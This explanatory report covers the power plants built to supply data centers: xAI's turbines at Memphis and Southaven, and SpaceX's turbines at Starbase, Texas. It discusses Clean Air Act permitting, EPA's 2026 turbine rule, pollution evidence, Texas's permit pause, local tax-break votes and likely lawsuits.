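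The ruling is the latest step listed in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. In May, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the turbines while the case continues. That request appears to be pending.

### When a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

Under the Clean Air Act, a stationary source of pollution needs a permit before construction. The engine in a movable machine, such as a bulldozer or a portable generator, is a "nonroad engine." EPA regulates these engines mainly through their manufacturers, so a company can usually bring one to a site without an air permit.

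A turbine on a trailer could seem to fit either category. Under federal rules, the answer depends on four things:

1. **Whether it is portable.** EPA's definition of a nonroad engine includes equipment that people can carry or move from place to place, and a trailer counts as evidence of that.
2. **Whether it is the right kind of engine.** The definition covers internal combustion engines but does not mention turbines, as the law firm Clark Hill notes.
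3. **Whether a federal standard for stationary sources already covers it.** If one does, the machine cannot be a nonroad engine.
4. **How long it stays.** A portable engine loses its nonroad status if it remains in one place for more than 12 months. Replacing it with another that does the same job does not restart the clock.

Mississippi's letter dealt only with the first and last points. The third is the NAACP's strongest argument. The 2006 version of EPA's standard for stationary turbines applies to any that burn at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour. A 13 MW turbine burns roughly 14 times that much. Under the standard, a turbine on a vehicle is still stationary if it does not move while operating.

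"Mobile" is also an odd description for machines this large. Some weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

In court, xAI needed an exemption in Mississippi's air plan, which EPA has approved and federal courts can enforce. The plan exempts "mobile sources" but has no exemption for temporary ones. Brown held that, under the federal rules the plan adopts, the Southaven turbines are not mobile sources. Whether each turbine would be removed within a year therefore did not matter.

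### What EPA's 2026 rule settled

EPA updated its turbine standard in January 2026, while the Southaven fleet was growing. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) took effect on 15 January and covers turbines whose construction began after 13 December 2024. It created a category for temporary turbines, which EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) summarizes:

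- A temporary turbine can stay in one place for up to 24 months. If it stays longer, EPA treats it as though it had never been temporary.
- An owner cannot swap one temporary turbine for another to get around that limit.
- The exhaust can contain up to 25 ppm of NOx.
- The owner needs proof that the turbine meets this limit but does not have to test it every year.

The category is for "stationary temporary" turbines, so EPA did not accept that a turbine becomes a nonroad engine because it is on a trailer or will leave soon. The 24-month limit applies only to this equipment standard. It does not exempt a turbine from needing an air permit during that time, because permit requirements come from other parts of the Clean Air Act and from state plans.

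EPA's rule exempts portable turbines that qualify as nonroad engines, but no turbine can use the exemption until EPA writes nonroad standards for them, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. This reading is notable because Trinity advised xAI at Southaven and prepared SpaceX's turbine registration in Texas. Some supporters of the lawsuit go further and say that EPA ruled in January that such turbines need permits. EPA did confirm that they are stationary for now, but it might change that by writing nonroad standards.

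If EPA writes those standards, portable turbines could stop counting toward a site's total emissions. At Starbase, that might remove the temporary turbines, but not the eight permanent ones, from the dispute over whether to combine the turbines' emissions with those of the fuel cells.

The federal rule would have little effect on NOx at Starbase because the Texas permit is stricter. The permit's limit of about 3.6 ppm is one-seventh of what EPA allows for temporary turbines. It is also below EPA's toughest limit of 5 ppm. The eight permanent turbines are probably large enough for that limit to apply if they run at more than 45% of capacity over a year.

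*EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026), by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, calls the rule far weaker than the version EPA proposed in 2024. EPA expects the rule to cut NOx by at most 296 tons a year nationwide by 2032, only slightly more than the Starbase turbines may emit.

### What people have measured around Memphis

The best evidence shows that the turbines ran, how many there were and what equipment they had. Their effect on the air people breathe is much harder to show.

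Thermal images show that turbines were running at Southaven, as they did in Memphis. On 31 October 2025, a photographer flew over the site and recorded at least nine of the 18 turbines in operation, including five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. In January 2026, almost two weeks after EPA issued its new rule, Floodlight used a thermal camera on a drone to film turbines running there.

The City of Memphis tested the air in June 2025, when the turbines at Colossus 1 were still a local controversy. Its contractor sampled the air at three places on two days, and the city announced that none of the ten pollutants tested had reached dangerous levels. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the tests left out ozone, that the contractor had put equipment too close to buildings, and that the wind might have carried the exhaust elsewhere.

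Most of these objections are reasonable. Two days of samples can show that the air was not dangerous at those places and times, but they cannot establish a yearly average or how bad the air gets in the worst hours. The lack of an ozone test matters less than it seems, because much of the ozone from the turbines would have formed far downwind.

Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide from before and after xAI began operating. They found that peak levels around the data center had risen by 79%, as Chow reported in Time in 2025.

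A satellite can cover the whole area and compare it with earlier years, which the city's tests could not do. But it measures nitrogen dioxide through the full depth of the atmosphere, in blocks several miles across, so it does not show how much more people breathe at ground level. Peaks also depend heavily on the weather. Southwest Memphis has other large sources of NOx, including a refinery, a gas power plant and heavy truck traffic, and the comparison cannot easily separate their emissions from those of the turbines. The finding is consistent with pollution from xAI but does not measure how much the turbines contributed.

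The Daily Memphian reported in July 2025 that a nonprofit was installing its own air sensors near the data center. Long-term monitoring could reveal more than either earlier effort, especially if it measured air quality before and after xAI removed its temporary turbines.

The most useful evidence for Southaven may be the air model that MZX Tech had to produce for the permanent plant. The NAACP cites it in its brief. The model predicted that pollution would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers (about 12 miles) from the stacks. Exceeding one of these screening levels usually means that the company must study the plant together with other sources. It does not mean that the air would break a federal limit.

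The model assumed 425 tons of NOx a year, about a quarter of what the first 27 temporary turbines could emit. The Starbase turbines may emit 249 tons. The centers of Brownsville, Matamoros and Los Fresnos are within 12 miles of that site. The Southaven result does not apply directly to Starbase, because the weather, stacks and emissions differ, but it shows that a plant with modern controls can have effects worth studying 12 miles away.

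NAACP members say the turbines have made them worry, change their habits and lose sleep. One, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the plant, wears earplugs at night and fears that the exhaust will damage her lungs. Such testimony can be enough for an organization to sue, but it does not establish how many people the turbines have made ill.

Noise has had the most immediate effect. The company built a $7 million sound wall at Southaven, but Gaffney found that inside nearby homes the turbines still sounded like a plane taking off and never leaving. Residents have filed a separate class action over the noise. Starbase could have similar problems, since SpaceX plans to use some of the same machines there.

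### The cases side by side

| | Colossus 1, Memphis | Southaven, Mississippi | Starbase, Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit before the turbines ran | No | No | Yes |
| Temporary turbines | Up to 35, about 420 MW | Grew from 18 to 69, about 1,775 MW | 35, about 748 MW |
| NOx controls on them | None, according to opponents | SCR on 14 of the first 33 | Exhaust treatment, almost certainly SCR |
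| Yearly NOx from temporary turbines | No limit | No limit | 248.86 tons |
| Later equipment | 15 turbines with SCR, up to 87 tons of NOx | Permit for 41 turbines, about 425 tons | Eight larger turbines, 244 tons; fuel cells under review, 57 tons |
| Public notice | None at first; over 1,000 comments on the later permit | None at first; public review of the later permit | None required |
| Nearby people | Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood | Homes half a mile away and a school a mile away | City center 9 miles away, some homes much closer |
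| Existing air | Too much ozone | Too much ozone | Too many fine particles, little ozone |
| Government | County approved the permit and rejected an appeal | State exempted the turbines; governor opposed the lawsuit | State approved the permit; local governments decide only on taxes |

The Southaven plant is the better comparison for Starbase because it is larger, newer and better documented. With 27 turbines, it could emit 0.7 to 0.8 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, depending on which ratings are right, compared with a limit of 0.14 at Starbase. If Starbase emitted at that limit, SpaceX could generate about three-quarters as much electricity under its yearly cap as the 27 turbines could, with about a seventh of the NOx.

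The two plants' estimated emission rates are nearly the same for fine particles. The NAACP's lawyers estimated that the 27 turbines at Southaven could emit 182 tons of PM2.5 a year, or about 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour. EPA's average emission factors give about 0.07 pounds for the Starbase turbines. The similarity is expected because SCR does not remove particles, but it matters because Brownsville already has too many of them. Starbase's biggest improvement over Southaven is in nitrogen oxides, and that reduction would have mattered more in Memphis.

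Formaldehyde deserves more attention in both places. A plant that could emit 10 tons of it a year is a major source of hazardous pollution, which brings separate federal requirements. The NAACP estimated 19 tons for the 27 turbines at Southaven. Without an oxidation catalyst, the Starbase turbines could emit about 13 tons even at 54% of full output, but a good catalyst should keep them well below 10.

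### Where the parallel holds

SpaceX is using much of the same method in Texas. It plans to start with trailer-mounted turbines of several models, add permanent ones later, and avoid waiting for the grid. The consultant and two of the turbine models are also the same.

Both areas also officially meet federal air standards, even though monitors around Memphis show more ozone than the limits allow and the monitor in Cameron County shows far too much PM2.5. Mississippi's air plan requires a new major source to obtain offsets wherever pollution exceeds a federal limit, whatever the area's official status. The appeal against the 41-turbine permit relies on this rule. SpaceX's Texas permit has no such requirement.

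SpaceX may also have partly repeated xAI's timing. Thomas says satellite images show that SpaceX began installing the temporary turbines at Starbase before it received its permit. Texas requires approval before construction starts, so the installation could be a violation if it went beyond the early work the rules allow. The images do not show that the turbines were running, whereas at Southaven all of the first 18 turbines were powering the data center within about three months of the first one's arrival.

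Opponents are probably most worried by how fast xAI's turbine fleet in Southaven grew, from a planned 16 to 69 in less than a year. SpaceX could not do exactly the same at Starbase, because its permit lists each turbine and limits their total NOx. It could still expand by applying for more permits, as it has already done with the fuel cells.

### Where it fails

The central complaint at Southaven is that xAI ran a power plant without a permit. In Texas, SpaceX applied for a permit first and has accepted a yearly limit. Opponents there object to how the company divided the project and how little review the state required. Calling Starbase "another Memphis" makes the Texas plant sound more like a clear violation than it is.

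Brownsville, however, is worse off in one respect, because SpaceX's Texas permit did not require an air model, a review of the best available controls or public comments. SpaceX's sister plant in Mississippi now has a permit based on all three, although dozens of temporary turbines had already run there before it was issued. SpaceX does have its Texas permit before operation, but a better standard for judging Starbase would be a full review finished before the turbines start.

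The legal difference also makes a lawsuit like the NAACP's harder to bring in Texas. Both states are in the Fifth Circuit, so if that court upheld Brown's ruling, federal judges in Texas would have to follow it. Such a decision would also confirm that a state agency's approval does not always protect a company. But in *CleanCOALition v. TXU Power* (2008), the Fifth Circuit held that citizens could not use one part of the Clean Air Act to sue over a planned plant that had a permit or was in the process of getting one.

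Opponents of the Starbase plant could respond that SpaceX has the wrong permit, because the turbines and fuel cells together need a full federal review. They would have to prove that the two should be reviewed together, and the Southaven case does not address that question.

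## Objections, support and the public decisions

Cameron County's refusal to consider a tax break is the only official decision against SpaceX at Starbase so far, and it does not stop the company from building. TCEQ could have refused a permit for the turbines and can still refuse one for the fuel cells. The other public bodies have less direct control.

| Body | What it decides | What it cannot do |
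| --- | --- | --- |
| TCEQ | Air permits | Grant or refuse tax breaks |
| Governor | Who sits on TCEQ, when a seat opens | Cancel a permit alone |
| Texas Legislature | Permit and tax law | Act before its session opens on 12 January 2027 |
| Cameron County | Its own property tax | Block the plant through zoning or an air permit |
| City of Starbase | Its own property tax and a development agreement | Change the air permit |
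| City of Brownsville | Nothing on this land since it left the city | Apply its planned data center rules there |

### Abbott's pause and how it ended

Opposition to data centers grew across Texas during 2026, among Republicans as well as Democrats. On 21 September, Governor Abbott directed TCEQ "to halt all permits sought by data centers" (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

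FracTracker Alliance, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, and Public Citizen checked whether TCEQ had complied. They found that TCEQ took 35 actions on data center projects in the following four weeks. It sped up 14 applications or assigned engineers to them, approved 11 construction sites under its stormwater rules, certified seven emissions estimates and issued three public notices.

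Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, answered that the pause applied to approving permits, so TCEQ could keep processing them. He also said no permits had been approved, which is hard to reconcile with the 11 stormwater approvals. TCEQ later said it had suspended the construction permits the groups had noticed. It also shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), reprinted from The Texas Tribune.

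Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. On Friday 13 November his office told TCEQ that ERCOT, the grid operator, had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect communities. TCEQ approved SpaceX's turbines the following Monday. Scott reports that TCEQ issued eight power generation permits that day, three of them to SpaceX, but describes only the one for the turbines. Thomas counted 2.9 GW of new on-site gas plants approved within a few days, about a quarter of it for SpaceX.

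Abbott's letter supports two end dates for the pause. He told state agencies to wait "until this information is acquired", and ERCOT arguably had the information by 5 November, when it reported replies from 93% of 465 projects. But he also wrote that TCEQ had to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", and ERCOT planned to deliver its full findings on 10 December. By that second measure, SpaceX got its permit 24 days before the pause was due to end.

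Public Citizen objected that TCEQ had restarted without sharing ERCOT's results or explaining how it would use them. That criticism is fair on either reading of the letter, since there was little point in collecting the information if TCEQ was not going to consider it. However, ERCOT's findings might have had little relevance to Starbase, because Abbott had asked for an audit of data centers that wanted to join the grid, and SpaceX's power plant would have no grid connection.

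The pause took up 53 of the 69 days SpaceX waited for its turbine permit. TCEQ either kept working on the application during the pause or needed only about two weeks to review it. Either possibility suggests that the fuel-cell decision could come well before 21 January, when another 69-day wait would end.

### What Governor-elect Hinojosa could do

Hinojosa promised during her campaign to keep data center approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. She takes office on 19 January 2027. Thomas found 38 pending permits for on-site gas plants and estimated that TCEQ could approve another 6 to 10 GW before then. He made that estimate before the public learned of SpaceX's 4.3 GW of fuel cells, so it may not include them.

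If TCEQ has not decided on the fuel cells by 19 January, Hinojosa could ask it to wait, as Abbott did. It is less clear that she could force it to, because three commissioners run TCEQ and a Texas governor has little direct authority over such an agency. She would also be asking Abbott's appointees to carry out the policy of the candidate who beat him.

Hinojosa could replace the commissioners only slowly, because they serve six-year terms and one term ends every two years, next in August 2027. The state constitution lets a governor remove her own appointees with the Senate's consent, but not a predecessor's. Unless someone leaves early, she could not appoint a majority until 2029. Public Citizen has called on the commissioners to resign, which would give her that majority much sooner.

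The turbine permit would be harder to undo. TCEQ can revoke a permit after notice and a hearing, but it needs grounds, such as a violation of the permit's conditions or an applicant's failure to disclose relevant facts. Opponents might argue that SpaceX should have mentioned the fuel cells when it registered the turbines. SpaceX could reply that TCEQ had the fuel-cell application three days before it approved the turbines. A new governor's opposition to data centers would not be sufficient grounds, and SpaceX would almost certainly sue if TCEQ revoked the permit for that reason.

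TCEQ could also amend the standard permit that SpaceX used, as it did in 2007. An amendment would require a public comment period and a vote by commissioners whom Abbott appointed. Existing plants would probably get time to adapt.

New laws could go further by requiring public notice, air modeling or a full review for large on-site power plants. The regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May. The Legislature normally cannot pass bills in the first 60 days, but Hinojosa could lift that restriction for data centers by declaring them an emergency matter. A law passed in March would still come too late for the fuel cells if TCEQ approved them in December or January. Legislators could tighten the rules for plants that already had permits, but companies that had spent billions of dollars would fight this.

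### The county's 3–2 vote

SpaceX asked Cameron County to waive all of its property tax on the project for ten years and offered to make yearly payments instead. On 17 November, after several hours in closed session, the commissioners voted against giving public notice of a 29 December hearing on the deal, Mosbrucker-Garza reported, so the county will not hold it.

County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr., who leads the commission, and Commissioner Joey Lopez voted to continue. Lopez told KRGV that he wanted to review the numbers "so that we had all the facts and figures" before voting for or against the tax break, according to Edwards. The main accounts of the meeting don't include reasons from the three who voted no. Marigny (2026), in *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*, describes only the general argument against such deals, which is that large companies may not need the help and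 their projects can increase demand for public services.

The commissioners had these estimates from SpaceX:

| | SpaceX's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Investment | $24 billion |
| Taxable value in the first year | $13.8 billion |
| Permanent jobs | About 500 |
| Construction jobs | About 5,550 |

At an illustrative county tax rate of 40 cents per $100 of value, $13.8 billion would bring in about $55 million in the first year, or roughly $110,000 for each permanent job. The tax break would have cost less than that, because SpaceX would have made its yearly payments. The commissioners were due to review the final terms at the next meeting.

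SpaceX responded on 19 November that the payments would have given the county steadier revenue. Computer chips lose value quickly, so the tax on a data center can fall sharply from one year to the next. The company warned that without a deal, the county's tax rate could also change.

This is a real problem, but whether SpaceX's solution was good depends on how much the company would have paid. If the $13.8 billion lost a fifth of its original value each year and SpaceX replaced nothing, the county would collect $55 million in the first year, $11 million in the fifth and about $166 million in all at the same tax rate. A fixed payment of $33 million a year would bring in the same total without the decline. A smaller payment would give the county stability but less money. SpaceX would probably replace many of its chips within those five years, which would raise the taxable value again and make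 the normal tax worth more.

Lopez said the request was "dead", though SpaceX said it was still interested in talking to local governments and did not say it would cancel or move the project. Without a county tax break, SpaceX would owe more tax, but $55 million is only about 0.2% of what it expects to spend on the first phase.

Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so the commissioners could not have rejected the plant as an unsuitable use of the land. SpaceX faces a more serious local vote in Cochise County, Arizona, where it wants to build a $50 billion data center. The county's planning and zoning commission is due to vote on a special land-use authorization on 9 December, the same day as the Starbase hearing. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the county to postpone the vote until state and federal agencies had reviewed the project, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX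 data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026). No Texas official has asked for a similar delay at Starbase.

### The Starbase hearing on 9 December

Starbase's three-member city commission will consider waiving all of the city's property tax on the project for ten years. Two of the members work for SpaceX, as Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*, found from the city's own records:

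| Member | Occupation |
| --- | --- |
| Mayor Robert "Bobby" Peden | SpaceX vice president for testing and launches in Texas |
| Commissioner Jordan Buss | SpaceX senior director of environmental, health and safety |
| Commissioner Lois Wallace | Runs clinical trials remotely for a pharmaceutical company |

Texas law does not necessarily prevent Peden and Buss from voting. A local official with a substantial interest in a company, which can include a salary from it, must normally disclose the interest and abstain from a decision that would specially affect that company. But if a majority of the members have similar interests and disclose them, they can all vote, and Peden and Buss are two of the three members. The exception lets a small city keep functioning, but it also lets SpaceX employees at Starbase decide how much tax SpaceX pays.

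The commission will also consider an economic development agreement. Texas cities can use these agreements to give companies grants, loans or other support. The hearing notice did not state what SpaceX would receive.

A tax break from Starbase would probably matter less to the public than one from the county. Starbase has few residents, most of whom have ties to SpaceX, and the company is almost certainly its largest taxpayer. Cameron County pays for services across a much larger area, and it would collect its own tax on the project whatever Starbase decides. School taxes would also remain, because Texas school districts cannot grant this kind of tax break.

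The hearing is scheduled for 7 p.m., and the city has invited the public to speak. It appears to be the first public hearing on the project. TCEQ did not have to hold one for the turbines, and the county's vote ended the plan for one on 29 December.

### What the critics object to

Critics have said more about how officials approved the plant than about what it would emit. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee who leads Public Citizen's campaign to monitor the agency, accused it of trying to move data center permits forward "quickly and quietly", starting with SpaceX's. She also said the plant "may have been under construction even without the required permit" (Scott).

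Critics also object to SpaceX's use of several smaller permits instead of one large one. Prior (2026), in *SpaceX's $24B Texas Data Center Triggers Legal Battles And A Gubernatorial Moratorium*, notes that other industries did this before data centers. That makes the practice less unusual but does not settle whether it is legal.

Critics may have focused on procedure because little information is public. Without an air model or a comment period, they have few figures to dispute beyond the yearly totals. Bekah Hinojosa's "toxic tour" in November covered industry along the whole ship channel, not just this plant. Brownsville's fine-particle pollution is the strongest environmental reason to worry about the turbines, but it has received little attention in the dispute.

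Objections to the tax abatement are separate from environmental objections. Someone could oppose the abatement and still want the data center, or accept the abatement but want cleaner generators. The county's vote is therefore poor evidence that its commissioners oppose the plant on environmental grounds.

Few of the named critics focus mainly on Musk. The complaint about Starbase's commission concerns SpaceX's influence over the city and would apply to any company whose employees held most of the seats. FracTracker and Public Citizen have also criticized permits for other companies' data centers. FracTracker wants to halt data center development across Texas, a much broader demand than a full review of one plant.

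Tribal opposition has so far concerned SpaceX's use of land. *Lawsuit seeks to stop SpaceX land exchange near Texas wildlife refuge* (Ardary, 2026) reports that a Native American tribe and several conservation groups sued the US Fish and Wildlife Service in June 2026 to block a land exchange with SpaceX. The exchange involves more than 700 acres of federally protected land in Cameron County. The lawsuit came before SpaceX filed for the turbines and does not challenge the power plant.

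### The case for the project

SpaceX argues that the data center would bring jobs, widen the local tax base and pay for public services. It also points to its promise of $200 million for Brownsville's water and wastewater systems, though its agreement with the city sets a maximum of $220 million. The company says the site is designed to "stand on its own" by generating its own electricity.

The construction jobs would be a large benefit while they lasted, especially in a city where about a quarter of residents live in poverty. The permanent benefit would be smaller, at one job for every $48 million invested. SpaceX has not said how many of the 500 jobs would go to people who already live in the area.

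Cameron County gave SpaceX an earlier tax abatement in 2014 to encourage it to set up there. By 2024 SpaceX had invested more than $3 billion at Starbase and had over 3,400 employees and contractors, according to the county. Greenwood points out that the county got these figures from SpaceX. The figures are also for rocket development, which needs far more people than a data center does.

In late November SpaceX said the project had already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. TCEQ had approved the turbines only about a week earlier, so much of the hiring probably happened before the permit. The workers could have been preparing the land or putting up computer buildings, which are subject to looser limits than turbines, so the early hiring does not show that SpaceX broke the permit rules.

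Speed is another argument for the project, though mainly from SpaceX's point of view. In its IPO documents, the company said it had brought the first group of computers online in 122 days at its original Memphis data center and in 91 days at the second. A full federal review of the Starbase turbines could have taken longer than either. Faster construction would bring tax revenue and jobs sooner, but Brownsville would get most of both even if SpaceX started a few months later.

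SpaceX defended its tax proposal in a public statement two days after the county vote, but it did not respond to questions about the turbine permit or early construction, according to Scott.

### Complaints and possible lawsuits

Environmental groups complained to TCEQ on 13 November that SpaceX had begun construction before it had a permit. TCEQ approved the permit three days later. The permit allows construction from that date but would not excuse earlier illegal work, so the agency could still investigate and impose a fine. The satellite images that Thomas analyzed support the complaint.

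Scott reports that SpaceX argues in its defense that federal law lets such turbines run for up to a year before they need a permit. It is unclear whether the company made this argument about Texas, since Scott also writes that it did not respond to the allegations about the site. The argument is weak either way, because it closely resembles the one that a federal judge rejected in the Southaven case on 30 October, and because Texas separately requires approval before construction. SpaceX would have a better defense if it could show that it had only delivered the turbines.

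No lawsuit against the Starbase power plant had become public by early December. Prior's headline refers to "legal battles", but the court cases he mentions concern permits for data centers in Georgia and North Carolina.

Opponents of the turbine permit would have until around 16 December to challenge it, since people affected by a TCEQ decision generally have 30 days to file a case in a Travis County district court. They would have to show how the plant affects them. The court would normally review whether TCEQ followed the law and had enough evidence for its decision, not whether the plant was a good idea. A challenge could focus on whether TCEQ should have considered the fuel-cell application before it approved the turbines.

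If TCEQ approves the fuel cells, opponents would have a second chance to sue, probably with a stronger case, because the agency would by then have received both applications and had to decide whether they were one project. SpaceX could keep building during the lawsuit unless a judge ordered it to stop.
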